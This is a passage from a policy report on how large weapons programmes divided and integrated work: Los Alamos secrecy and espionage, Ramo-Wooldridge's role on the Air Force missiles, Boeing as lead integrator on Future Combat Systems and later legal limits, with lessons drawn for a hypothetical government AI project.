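The project first tried to design the bomb with researchers working at separate institutions. In 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led a small group of theorists in California, while nine universities and institutes did related research under contract. According to Hawkins (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, by October the lack of an organization in one place was seriously hampering even the basic nuclear measurements and would make it impossible to engineer the weapon. Hawkins wrote this history in 1946 after serving as the laboratory's security agent, so he was describing arrangements he had helped to run. Still, the project's leaders did abandon the dispersed arrangement within months.

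Oppenheimer argued that scientists inside the new laboratory had to be able to talk freely. The work needed physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers, and many of the problems became apparent only once it was under way, so planners couldn't list in advance who would need to know about them. The bomb also had to be ready by the time the plants had produced enough material for it. Brusoni and Prencipe advise against dividing work among firms under these conditions, when change is fast and interactions are unpredictable.

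Oppenheimer accepted tight controls on outside contact in exchange for open discussion inside the laboratory. The Army put the laboratory on an isolated mesa behind two fences, and censors read the staff's mail from December 1943. Until the autumn of 1944, staff couldn't travel beyond the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency.

Edward Condon, a physicist who had come to help run the laboratory, thought these terms were unworkable because they still restricted contact with the project's other sites. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, he resigned on 26 April 1943, telling Oppenheimer that the policy amounted to working "with three hands tied behind your back".

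The weekly colloquium, where scientists discussed the laboratory's work, was the clearest departure from Groves's rule. Regular attendees would get a generally complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Hawkins concedes that the colloquium was hard to justify on narrow technical grounds, but thinks it mattered more for maintaining a sense of common effort and responsibility. Speakers took some precautions, such as leaving out certain quantities and avoiding details that had little scientific interest but could help an enemy.

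Groves complained that the colloquium encouraged too much discussion of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the compromise, which admitted scientists but not technicians. The laboratory defined a scientist as someone with a scientific degree or equivalent training, so a new graduate qualified but an experienced machinist generally didn't.

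Rules on documents were also loose. By June 1943 Oppenheimer had opened written material to anyone it would help to work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could approve access to particular facts. This was still a need-to-know rule, but scientists with a reason to share information now decided who needed it.

### The plutonium problem

Los Alamos originally planned to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium bombs. The gun would fire one piece of the material into another to form a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. If a stray neutron started the reaction while the pieces were still coming together, the bomb would blow itself apart after releasing only a small part of its energy.

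The laboratory therefore set a limit of 3 neutrons per minute from each gram of plutonium, and its chemists worked on removing the impurities that produced neutrons. By June 1944 their metal was within a factor of ten of the purity they needed. But plutonium from a reactor also contains plutonium-240, a heavier form that emits neutrons by itself. Chemists couldn't remove it because all forms of an element behave alike in chemical reactions.

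Plutonium-240 emits roughly 1,000 neutrons per second per gram. If it makes up 1% of the plutonium, each gram of the mixture emits about 10 per second, or 200 times the laboratory's limit. The simplified calculation below assumes a 5-kilogram core in which any neutron that appears during assembly ruins the explosion. If the core emits R neutrons per second and the vulnerable interval lasts t seconds, the chance of failure is 1 − e^(−Rt). The intervals used are assumed round numbers.

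| Method and material | Neutrons per second (R) | Vulnerable interval (t) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, plutonium at the laboratory's limit | 250 | 100 microseconds | 2.5% |
| Gun, plutonium with 1% plutonium-240 | 50,000 | 100 microseconds | 99.3% |
| Implosion, plutonium with 1% plutonium-240 | 50,000 | 3 microseconds | 14% |

Implosion squeezes the core with explosives on all sides, which is much faster than firing one piece into another with a gun. It was also much harder to design. The gun still worked for uranium, but Los Alamos gave up on a plutonium gun after measurements by Emilio Segrè's group in 1944.

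None of the performers had made a mistake. The reactor had produced plutonium, the chemists were close to their target, and the gun designers had a workable gun. The fault was in how these parts combined, like the arithmetic fault in the example of the four performers. Finding it required a laboratory that could measure the plutonium and also knew the speed of the gun.

In August 1944 the laboratory reorganized around implosion. It created one division for weapon physics and another for explosives, and the existing divisions had to work closely with both. Ordnance engineers had to check with the physicists and the explosives experts before simplifying a part. The theorists assigned people to experimental groups, attended those groups' meetings and advised them when asked. Hawkins reports that the implosion programme readily absorbed the chemists and physicists who had been working on the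 plutonium gun. The colloquium presumably helped, because people who had attended it already knew the outline of their new work.

Coordinating all this became too much for the laboratory's governing board, and a series of committees took over. In March 1945 a group of six, called the Cowpuncher Committee, began to direct the implosion programme and to publish a report twice a month on the progress of every group involved. Several people now shared the integrator's role, but each still knew the whole bomb design because each needed to see all of it.

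Los Alamos gave some of the work to a rocket group at the California Institute of Technology, which designed detonators, fuzes and other components and ran drop tests, but did no nuclear physics. This boundary was sensible but still caused trouble. In the spring of 1945, the two sites agreed that they misunderstood each other's responsibilities and weren't exchanging enough information, so they set up a liaison office, a teletype connection and regular flights.

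### Sites that knew too little

Groves enforced his rule more strictly between Los Alamos and the production sites. In June 1943 he, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange. Named representatives could discuss the chemistry of uranium and plutonium, for example, but not the design of reactors or weapons.

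Los Alamos also needed to know when it would receive material. The estimates it got that summer were vague and contradictory, and its governing board complained that it couldn't make a sensible schedule. Oppenheimer didn't get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November. This failed Groves's own standard, because people at Los Alamos lacked information they needed to do their jobs.

Ignorance was also dangerous at Oak Ridge. Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, told the story in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving large containers of uranium in solution. They planned to handle the purified uranium-235 in the same way. The officers in charge knew roughly how much a bomb required and thought the plant would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that water slows neutrons down, and that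 slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A far smaller quantity in solution could therefore start a chain reaction and kill the people in the room, though it wouldn't destroy a city.

Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain them. The Army didn't want the plant's staff to learn how the material worked. Oppenheimer had told Feynman to say, if he met resistance, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed, and engineers changed the plant's design.

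Feynman was recalling events from three decades earlier and enjoyed telling a good story, but the official record supports the outline of his account. Hawkins lists safety calculations for two Oak Ridge plants and notes that the physicist Edward Teller became adviser to the whole project on the risk of too much uranium-235 collecting in one place.

The staff at Oak Ridge needed only a short lesson about neutrons, not instruction in bomb design. Groves's rule would have allowed the lesson, since they needed it to do their jobs safely. But nobody who applied the rule at Oak Ridge knew about the danger, so nobody could judge who needed to know about it. Dividing work into compartments safely therefore takes some of the integrator's knowledge.

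Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the production of uranium-235 by eighteen months. He claimed people failed to put two and two together "because the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics, and it is hard to check how fast an open project would have gone. His colleague James Franck accepted that the Army had to be strict but said secrecy had carried a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

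### What the spies knew

At least three people at Los Alamos gave information to the Soviet Union during the war. The table draws on official histories and, for David Greenglass, on his testimony at the 1951 trial of his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius.

| Person | Post | Access | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist with the British team | Implosion theory, and a scientist's access to other work | Detailed information on the design of the bomb |
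| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, the youngest scientist at the site | Implosion experiments and the colloquium | Data on implosion and other parts of the design |
| David Greenglass | Army sergeant and machinist | Moulds for shaping the explosives | Sketches of the moulds and later a rough drawing of the bomb |

Fuchs's career offers the best test of whether the assembly site gave a spy more than a compartment would have. From December 1943 to August 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, one of the methods for separating uranium-235, and passed on papers about it. When he confessed in 1950 to Michael Perrin, a British atomic energy official, he said he had understood the scale of the American programme and the importance of plutonium only after he moved to Los Alamos. He therefore had much more to give at Los Alamos, the integrator, than in New York, though he was equally willing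 to spy in both places.

But his job at Los Alamos was implosion theory, so he would have seen a central part of the design even under a strict need-to-know rule. He might have seen less if the British scientists had worked as a separate group on problems chosen by their own head. The laboratory's leaders considered this, but instead placed the British scientists throughout nearly all the divisions.

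Hall probably benefited more from openness. He had graduated from Harvard at 18, and his degree admitted him to the colloquium. Nobody can now separate what he learned there from what he learned in his own experiments. The Department of Energy says his material confirmed Fuchs's and was an important supplement to it. Sharing a secret with many people therefore raises the chance of a leak and can also let a foreign government check one spy's report against another's.

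The risk of a spy also grew with the number of people who had access. Los Alamos was planned for about 100 scientists but soon outgrew that number. If each of 100 people had an independent 1% chance of being willing to spy, the chance that at least one was willing would be 63%. With 300 people, it would be 95%.

Compartmentalization limited what Greenglass could reveal, but it didn't stop him from piecing together a rough picture of the whole bomb. As a machinist, he had no place in the colloquium, and he knew most about the moulds he worked on. In 1966 Philip Morrison and Henry Linschitz, who had both worked on the bomb, swore that the drawing of it he reproduced for the court was crude and inaccurate. They were supporting the appeal of Morton Sobell, whom the jury had convicted alongside the Rosenbergs, so they had a reason to minimize the drawing's value. Still, Greenglass couldn't explain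 why the design worked, as a physicist like Fuchs could.

Compartmentalized sites had spies too. Staff at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley passed information to Communist Party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. In Chicago, a Soviet agent obtained considerable technical information from laboratory employees, one of whom later took highly classified papers to an Army post in Canada. George Koval, a Soviet agent drafted into the US Army, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that prepared polonium for the bomb's trigger. His safety work let him move between areas that other employees couldn't enter. Russia honoured him publicly in 2007, but how much he contributed is uncertain.

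The National Counterintelligence Center judges that the Soviet Union gained the most useful information from Los Alamos. Open discussion there may not have been to blame, because the bomb's design was a more valuable secret than most, and a laboratory without open discussion would have held it too. The separation between sites also limited what the Los Alamos spies could give away. They could describe a bomb, but a country building one still needed reactors or separation plants, which took up most of the project's money and labour. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, closely based on the American plutonium design, in August 1949, four years after it received the description.

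### Watching Oppenheimer and missing Fuchs

Groves gave Oppenheimer responsibility for security policy inside the laboratory. This reassured scientists that the Army wouldn't control their conversations, but it also meant that the head of the integrating organization supervised the flow of information within it. A security committee of three laboratory members, including Hawkins, met with an Army intelligence officer to discuss passes, unattended papers and careless talk.

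The Army watched Oppenheimer closely. In June 1943 Boris Pash, a counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Pash suggested replacing him, training a deputy who could take over, or warning him and assigning bodyguards who would also keep a check on him. The first option would have given the integrator's role to someone else, and the second would have made that possible later. In July, when the laboratory was only a few months old, Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance regardless of the information against him, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later acknowledged that an agency concerned only with security would have refused the clearance.

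Most of the other supervision caught carelessness. Night patrols at Los Alamos collected about thirty unsecured documents a week. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports more than 1,500 leak investigations across the project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, and investigators found only about a hundred instances of espionage. Federal agents did uncover the spies at Berkeley and Chicago during the war, and dismissed or reassigned them.

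They missed all three at Los Alamos. Groves had relied on British assurances about Fuchs, and because clearance was slow, the laboratory also had members vouch for one another's loyalty. The fences and censorship did little to stop people who met their contacts in person off site. Hall made his first contact on leave in New York, Fuchs handed over papers while visiting his sister in Massachusetts, and Greenglass met a courier in Albuquerque. All three first passed on Los Alamos material after the laboratory began to relax its travel rules in August 1944. The timing may be partly a coincidence, since Fuchs and Greenglass only arrived that month.

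The open laboratory also made spies harder to notice. A physicist who asked about explosives or metallurgy would have attracted attention in a strict compartment, but such questions were part of the job at Los Alamos. American codebreakers did not identify Fuchs until 1949, from wartime Soviet telegrams, when he was already a senior scientist in Britain's atomic programme.

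## Hired integrators in US weapons programmes: ballistic missiles and Future Combat Systems

A company hired as a government's integrator has a conflict of interest, because it sees its rivals' designs, helps decide what the government needs and could profit from supplying it. Los Alamos didn't have this conflict because it had no products to sell. The Air Force tried to remove the conflict when it hired an integrator for its ballistic missiles in 1954. The Army accepted more of it in 2003, when it hired Boeing to integrate a family of weapons called Future Combat Systems.

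### A company to direct other companies

In February 1954 a committee chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force that its intercontinental missile project needed a radical reorganization. The aircraft company Convair was developing the missile, Atlas. The committee wanted a new group of exceptionally able scientists and engineers to take control of the whole project, including Convair's part.

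The Air Force turned to the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, which Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had just founded. Ramo (1999), in *NASA Oral History*, recalled the missile programme starting "out of the blue".

Ramo-Wooldridge's role took some months to settle, according to a history attached to the report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee (1960). In July 1954 von Neumann's advisers unanimously rejected the Air Force's first plan for dividing responsibilities, because they thought no aircraft company had the scientific depth to take charge of the whole missile. Donald Quarles, a senior defence official at the meeting, said there were two options. Ramo-Wooldridge could be a small technical staff while an airframe company took responsibility for the system, or it could take over systems engineering and technical direction and grow as large as the work required. The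 Air Force chose the second option in September.

Systems engineering meant working out what each part had to do and how the parts would fit together. Technical direction meant telling the companies that made the parts what to change. These companies, called associate contractors, had contracts with the Air Force, not with Ramo-Wooldridge. The Air Force also made the policy decisions and chose the suppliers. Ramo-Wooldridge's staff gave technical advice on bids but had no say in the final choice (Air Force/Space Digest, 1964).

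So the Air Force split the role between the company, which would build up the know-how, and the government, which kept the power to hire, pay and dismiss everyone involved. The company's offices were next to those of the Air Force's missile division, which made everyday decisions quicker.

### Why Ramo-Wooldridge could not make hardware

The Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from developing or producing the missile or any of its components. In August 1954 the missile division told its superiors that a new company with no motive to make or sell missiles could give objective technical advice.

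If two firms offered guidance systems for Atlas, for example, an integrator that made a third could write the specification to favour its own. Even an honest integrator would learn how its rivals' designs worked while checking them, and could use that knowledge in the next competition. Rivals who expected this would have good reason to hide their best ideas. The ban made it much harder for Ramo-Wooldridge to profit from either bias or inside knowledge, at least on missiles.

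The ban also meant that Ramo-Wooldridge could not build an Atlas without other companies' factories, even if it knew better than anyone how the missile fitted together. The same ban would achieve less in the AI project with four performers, because the integrator could copy the finished weights without a factory.

### The complaints and the merger

Manufacturers were used to designing weapons themselves, but Ramo-Wooldridge and the Air Force's missile division took over many of their traditional prerogatives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Convair had already done much of the development of Atlas under earlier programmes and with its own money, so there was less for an integrator to redesign. The later missiles, Titan and Minuteman, relied much more on systems engineering, which left manufacturers with less of the design work.

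The company also grew quickly. Its missile work became a separate unit, Space Technology Laboratories, which took on work well beyond its original purpose. It built spacecraft, including Pioneer 1, which the United States launched in October 1958. The original ban covered the missile and its components, so a space probe was arguably allowed. But other companies hoping to sell spacecraft to the government now had to compete with a firm that the government trusted to judge their designs.

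That same month Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, a manufacturer of car and aircraft parts that had financed it from the start. The merged company, Thompson Ramo Wooldridge (later TRW), made Space Technology Laboratories a subsidiary with its own board but kept an ownership stake. The engineers who directed the missile contractors therefore worked for a firm partly owned by another contractor. The ban still applied to the missiles, but its original justification was that the integrator had no interest in selling hardware, and TRW clearly had such an interest.

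In 1959 a House subcommittee chaired by Chet Holifield held hearings on how the Air Force managed its missiles. Rival companies complained that Space Technology Laboratories had privileged access to their work and could pass the advantage to its parent company. The subcommittee recommended turning Space Technology Laboratories into a non-profit organization.

### From Space Technology Laboratories to the Aerospace Corporation

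In September 1959 the Secretary of the Air Force asked for a separate review by a committee, which Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology chaired. The committee's report, delivered in early 1960, contains the history of the company's appointment. The members included the aviator Charles Lindbergh and executives from Hughes Aircraft and Bendix, which sold equipment to the armed services. Some of them might have been expected to favour the hardware companies.

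They nevertheless concluded that the arrangement had worked extremely well, in both engineering quality and speed of development, citing how quickly Atlas and the shorter-range Thor entered operational service. This is good evidence that a hired integrator can do the job, but weaker evidence that the hardware ban explains the success. Atlas had the highest national priority from September 1955, with ample money and special committees that kept decisions moving through the Defense Department. A company allowed to make parts might also have succeeded under those conditions.

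The committee still wanted the arrangement to end. Space Technology Laboratories had grown far beyond what anyone had planned, and many people worried that the Air Force would end up with an "arsenal", an establishment that both designed and produced its weapons. The committee also feared that the company's position would restrict competition between technical ideas. But the Air Force couldn't just dismiss the company, because it still didn't have enough expertise to direct such work without a contractor.

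The committee proposed splitting the integrator's work between a permanent civilian organization and competing companies. The civilian organization would advise the Air Force on new ideas, sketch initial designs, evaluate proposals and monitor progress. The companies would eventually take over the detailed planning and technical direction of particular projects. The committee thought Thor and Atlas could move to industry soon, but that Titan, Minuteman and the satellites would take longer.

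The members thought the permanent organization would have to stay out of competition for experimental systems and new technical approaches as well as production hardware. A company that proposes a new kind of satellite has an interest in seeing the Air Force choose it, even if another firm would build it.

In June 1960 the Air Force sponsored the creation of a non-profit company, the Aerospace Corporation, to do this work. According to a statement of its role reproduced by The Black Vault, private industry would normally be responsible for detailed systems engineering and technical direction. The corporation could do such work only in special cases, each approved by the Secretary of the Air Force.

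The organization taking over the role could inherit an office and a contract, but it had to recruit people to get much of the know-how. Background notes attached to the Management Study Committee's report, which not every member endorsed, discuss how to match the old salaries and give staff pension credit for their years at Ramo-Wooldridge. One comment, which at least three members supported, warned against making staff choose too quickly between careers at the two organizations, because urgent projects still needed them.

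The old integrator also kept what it had learned. Space Technology Laboratories continued its engineering work on Atlas, Titan and Minuteman, and TRW went on to build satellites. The change clearly reduced the conflict of interest that could bias advice, because the Air Force now had an adviser with nothing to sell. But it also left more organizations with the know-how, which might have made things worse for a planner trying to keep a dangerous capability in as few hands as possible.

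A non-profit can also have an interest in growing. According to the background notes, only the Air Force could control the size of such a corporation, by limiting the work it assigned, while negotiated fees might restrain a commercial company more automatically.

When General Schriever, who had led the missile division, took command of the Air Force's research and development, he applied the missile programme's methods to all major weapons, according to the foreword to Johnson's history of Air Force development. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara then adopted them to increase his control over the services.

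### An army divided into branches

Future Combat Systems was meant to replace most of the Army's combat equipment with crewed and uncrewed vehicles and other systems linked by a shared information network. The main account of the integrator's role is *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Future Combat Systems required engineers to design 14 major weapon systems or platforms at the same time. It depended on at least 46 critical technologies, and as many as 170 complementary systems and programmes had to fit its schedule. It also needed about 100 network interfaces and an estimated 63 million lines of software, more than three times as much software as the Joint Strike Fighter, a new combat aircraft. The Army planned to finish development in about five and a half years, less time than it typically needed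 for a single weapon. It expected to equip 15 brigades eventually, and estimates of the total investment ranged from $163 billion to more than $200 billion.

GAO reports that the Army's "compartmentalized workforce" didn't suit this kind of work. The infantry, armour, artillery and aviation branches had traditionally each developed their own weapons without checking during development whether the weapons would work together. The Army then tried to integrate the finished products, with little success. It also separated the soldiers who set requirements from the officials who managed development. These divisions came from the Army's organization, not secrecy, but they caused the same difficulty as at Oak Ridge, because people who knew one part had little idea what the others needed.

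The Army also had too few specialists in software and networks, although software controlled an estimated 95% of the programme's performance. The Defense Department had cut its civilian workforce by 38% between 1989 and 2002, and many of the people it lost had managed purchases. Separate offices for each vehicle would have needed staff that the Army didn't have.

In May 2003 the Army hired Boeing as lead systems integrator, a contractor that partly takes the government's place in defining, managing and assembling a system made by many other contractors. Boeing hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to help. Like the Air Force in 1954, the Army hired an integrator because it lacked expertise, but it gave Boeing more control over the other contractors than the Air Force had given its integrator.

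| Part of the role | Ramo-Wooldridge on missiles | Boeing on Future Combat Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with the main builders | Held by the Air Force | Held by Boeing |
| Choice of builders | Technical advice, with no final vote | Ran the main competitions, subject to an Army veto |
| Making parts | No missile or missile component | Two important software systems |
| Production | Ineligible | Army planned to hire Boeing for early production |

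One of Boeing's two software systems was like a computer's operating system. Every vehicle and sensor would have to work with it, and GAO concluded that the whole programme depended on it. The other displayed battlefield information to soldiers. Boeing, as integrator, had awarded the contract for the other system to another part of Boeing after a competition.

The Army's original agreement let Boeing and SAIC compete for subcontracts if they took precautions against conflicts of interest. The contract that replaced it in 2006 prohibited both companies from competing for any further subcontracts, but Boeing kept the software work it already had.

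The Army separated development from production because it believed that defence contractors usually made their money in production and so gave development too little attention. An integrator that might not be kept for production would have to earn its profit by developing the system well. But by 2007 the Army planned to hire Boeing for early production too. *Defense Acquisition* (Grasso 2008), a report for Congress, quotes a GAO official who describes this as giving up "a key point of leverage" over the company, the power to choose another producer.

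### How the Army became responsible for Boeing's decisions

In Future Combat Systems, Army and Boeing staff made decisions jointly in mixed teams, so problems could come up early and the two organizations could change plans together when priorities changed. A customer can instead keep its contractor at a distance by writing a detailed specification and reviewing the work every few months. This preserves the customer's independence, but months of work may go in the wrong direction between reviews.

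GAO didn't regard this as improper, but it was concerned that an official who has helped make a decision is poorly placed to judge it later. In 2004 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Defense Department, raised the same concern, pointing out that Army staff were both Boeing's teammates and the customer's representatives.

For example, the Army wanted the armoured vehicles to weigh no more than 24 tons so that a C-130 transport aircraft could carry them. But a light armour that the Army was developing outside Boeing's contract performed worse than expected, so vehicles that light wouldn't have protected their crews. After studying the problem with Boeing, the Army raised the limit to as much as 29 tons, and the vehicles then needed the larger C-17. The Army couldn't fairly blame Boeing for missing the original requirement, because its own armour had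 fallen short and it had agreed to the change.

The same difficulty affected the choice of suppliers. Army officials helped select them down to the fourth tier, including the company that would make a system to protect vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades. This gave the Army more influence than usual and Boeing less opportunity to favour its usual suppliers. But the Army would be partly responsible for choosing any supplier that performed badly.

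The Army's test command normally assesses independently whether a weapon works. But for Future Combat Systems, Boeing jointly led the test organization, planned much of the development testing and recommended how many prototypes to build. Members of the Army's test community worried that they couldn't be independent while relying so heavily on the company whose design they were testing.

The Army was also short of people to check Boeing's work. On the team developing the network, the integrator had 28 representatives for every Army representative. On the team for crewed ground vehicles, where the Army had more experience, it had about 15. These ratios count service contractors as Army representatives, so the Army's own staff were even more outnumbered. The Army was weakest in the field where it most needed independent advice, which is predictable when a customer hires an integrator to supply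 expertise it lacks.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense was further from the programme and could have supervised it, but it mostly accepted the Army's plans. In 2003 it approved the start of development on condition that another decision review be held 18 months later, but that review never took place. In 2006 its own cost analysts estimated the cost at 24% to 43% above the Army's figure, but it let the Army use the lower one. The law also required the Defense Secretary to assess the programme if unit costs grew too much, but the department classed nearly all of the increase as changes in scope, which exempted it from the assessment.

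### Why most of the money came before the tests

Boeing's 2006 contract was worth $17.5 billion, with $15.2 billion in costs and up to about $2.3 billion in fees. The Army would reimburse Boeing's allowable costs as the work went on, and Boeing promised its best efforts rather than a working system. Most contracts to develop new weapons have such terms, since few companies would guarantee technology that doesn't yet exist.

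The critical design review was planned for 2011. A design should be stable enough to build by that review, but the Army planned to demonstrate the individual prototypes and the combined system only afterwards. By the time of the review, Boeing would have spent about 80% of the contract's costs on designing the systems and paying subcontractors, and the Army would have reimbursed it. The fees followed a similar pattern, as these totals from GAO's yearly figures show.

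| Period | Incentive fee available | Fixed fee | Total | Share of all fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to the 2011 design review | $945 million | $979 million | $1,924 million | 84% |
| 2012 to 2015 | $199 million | $155 million | $354 million | 16% |

Suppose Boeing earned every fee up to the review, and then the prototypes failed so badly that the company earned no further incentive fee. It would still receive the remaining fixed fee, for a total of about $2.08 billion, or 91% of the maximum. The Army could therefore withhold only about 9% of the fees if the systems failed their first demonstrations.

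The Army's argument for this schedule was reasonable. It wanted Boeing to plan carefully early on, and some earlier contracts had put too little money into planning. But the criteria for the early fees were weak. At the first event under the new contract, Boeing received the full fee of about $100 million. This required completing tasks such as updating an analysis of the force's effectiveness, but the criteria didn't specify how effective the force had to be.

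GAO had also found that weapons programmes tend to run into trouble after the design review. In a group of completed programmes, development costs grew by about 28% on average, and roughly 20 percentage points of that came after the review. Engineers often discover expensive faults only when they build and test prototypes. An integrator's most important work is making the parts function together, and the hardest test of that work would therefore come after most of the payment had been made.

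Boeing's fee also depended on work that other companies did. Across the 2006 contract and the earlier agreement, Boeing could earn $2.7 billion in fees while doing about $8.7 billion of the work itself, a profit of roughly 30% on its own share. Subcontractors' fees counted as part of Boeing's costs. If a subcontractor did $100 million of work for a 15% fee, Boeing's estimated costs would include $115 million, and a 15% fee on that would add about $17 million. Later overruns wouldn't increase Boeing's fee, but a larger programme at the outset would, so an integrator that helped to define the programme could gain by making it larger.

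### Was the relationship typical?

The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendations but disputed its description of the relationship with Boeing. The department considered the relationship typical of a prime contract for a major weapon, because Boeing did a substantial part of the development work. It also said GAO had confused the Army's operational requirements, which describe what soldiers need, with the design specifications that Boeing was helping to write.

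GAO partly accepted the second point and changed its wording to say that Boeing refined the requirements. It did not change its position on the first. An ordinary prime contractor manages the parts of one weapon, whereas Boeing managed what would normally have been separate programmes on the government's behalf. GAO acknowledged that there was no agreed definition of a lead systems integrator, so the disagreement was partly a matter of opinion.

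Boeing's $8.7 billion was about 48% of the total estimated costs. Many people would call that share substantial, but GAO says it was low compared with other major prime contractors, and Boeing made none of the hardware. The department was right that Boeing's contract had much in common with others, since best-effort contracts and early payments were ordinary in defence work. However, it was much less common for one contractor to be responsible for so many programmes at once.

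The label also had legal consequences. Grasso explains that a 2006 law defined one kind of lead systems integrator as a prime contractor that the government does not expect to do a substantial portion of the work. Under the department's description, Boeing would probably fall outside that definition. The department reviewed 60 contracts under the law and found that 39 met some but not all of the requirements for this kind of integrator. The other 21 fell under a second definition, for companies hired mainly to help the government with its own purchasing. A rule about integrators may therefore apply to few companies if the customer can decide who counts as one.

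### What went wrong with Future Combat Systems

In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the programme's armoured vehicles. He argued that their design didn't reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan, and also criticized a fee structure that gave the government little leverage over costs. In June the department ended Future Combat Systems as a single programme, though the Army continued to develop some of its parts separately.

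Much of the trouble began before Boeing's performance could have affected the programme. When the department approved the programme in 2003, all 49 of its critical technologies were immature, although department policy called for mature ones at that stage. (The Army later removed three from the list, which is why GAO counted 46 in 2007.) The schedule was shorter than for a typical single weapon. The light armour was the Army's responsibility. By 2006 an independent estimate put the investment cost at $150 billion or more, about double the Army's original estimate of $77 billion in constant dollars. Any integrator, including a well-staffed Army office, would have struggled under these conditions.

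Hiring an outside integrator made the plan look feasible and then made it harder to correct. Without one, the Army would have had to confront its lack of staff in 2003, and might have started with fewer systems. Once the work began, the Army had too few experts to challenge Boeing, shared responsibility for Boeing's decisions and had agreed to pay most of the fees before the main demonstrations. GAO didn't consider the idea of a lead systems integrator necessarily flawed, but concluded that the government should treat any proposal for one as a risk from the outset, because it may be a sign that the government is attempting something it can't manage.

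The contrast with the missile programme only partly supports this judgement. The Air Force also lacked expertise in 1954 and began with unproven technology, yet it got working missiles. It had top priority for national resources, and it developed Titan alongside Atlas, so the failure of one design might not have ended the effort. The systems in Future Combat Systems all relied on the same network and operating software. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that a hardware ban would have saved the Army's programme. But they suggest that an integrator is easier to supervise when the government signs the contracts with the builders and can replace a builder without asking the integrator.

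### The Coast Guard takes the role back

The Coast Guard had similar difficulties with Deepwater, a programme to replace its ships and aircraft. The integrator was a joint venture of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, which also made such equipment. Critics complained of cost overruns and design faults, and accused the integrator of certifying its own work. A Northrop Grumman executive told Congress that self-certification had occurred only in some foreign contracts.

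In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would gradually take over as integrator, but here too the customer could take back authority much faster than it could build in-house expertise. Richard Skinner, the inspector general of its parent department, expected the change to take at least two or three years because the service had to build that expertise first.

Grasso explains why handing the role to another company would also be hard. The government could hold a new competition every few years, but the existing integrator would know the programme far better than any challenger, and a change would disrupt the work. The integrator's advantage over its military supervisors was also likely to grow, because most senior officers moved to new posts every three years while the integrator stayed and learned more.

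### Limits on integrators today

Congress responded with two main restrictions. The defence authorization act for 2007 led to a rule that a company acting as lead systems integrator on a major Defense Department system may not have a direct financial interest in developing or building any part of it. The following year's act ruled out most new contracts for integrator functions from October 2010 and required the Defense Secretary to build up the government's workforce so that the department could eventually stop using private integrators. Under *6 U.S.C. § 396*, the ban on financial interests also applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, for contracts made after 1 July 2007.

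Both Defense Department limits remain in DoD's *Class Deviation* (2026), the revised contracting rules that took effect on 17 February 2026. An integrator may still build part of a system if the Defense Secretary certifies to Congress that it won the work competitively and that the department guarded against conflicts of interest, or if a subcontractor chose it through a process the integrator didn't control. The limit on new contracts exempts companies that were already integrating the same system before 28 January 2008, which protected them from abrupt replacement.

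Another rule closely resembles the ban on Ramo-Wooldridge. A company that provides systems engineering and technical assistance on a major weapons programme may not also be a contractor or major subcontractor for developing or producing the weapon. The rule also applies to the company's affiliates, so it covers cases like TRW's part ownership of Space Technology Laboratories. Officials can make an exception if the department needs the company's expertise and can still get unbiased advice. The rules also require the department to get advice on system design from independent sources, such as federally funded research centres like the one the Aerospace Corporation runs.

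The older provisions may not all survive in their original form. The defence act of December 2025 repealed or amended 75 sections of earlier law, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. But the department's rules of February 2026 still cite the statutes behind both limits. Those rules came from an overhaul meant to keep only what was required by law or needed for sound purchasing, so the limits were probably still in force.

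These limits might not apply to a government-backed AI project. They cover only the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and Harris and Harris expect the Department of Energy to oversee such a project. Even at the Defense Department, an AI laboratory that trained the model itself would be doing a substantial portion of the work, so it could legally count as an ordinary prime contractor even though it would be the integrator and would hold the weights.

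## ARPA programmes with many performers: the ARPANET, the Autonomous Land Vehicle and CALO

Research agencies hire integrators too, usually to build something nobody has built before. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department renamed DARPA in 1972, pays for risky research with possible military uses. It has no laboratories of its own, so outside performers do all the work, including putting the parts together.

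Each programme has a manager at the agency who decides what to attempt, chooses the performers and controls their funding. The manager typically divides the problem into technical areas and assigns each to one or more performers. Often one performer integrates the results and a separate team tests them. A performer in one area mostly sees its own work and the interfaces to it. The integrator sees what everyone delivers and how the pieces behave together, while the testers may see only how the combined system behaves. The manager can ask all of them for information but rarely has the staff to review it in detail.

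### A small computer at every site

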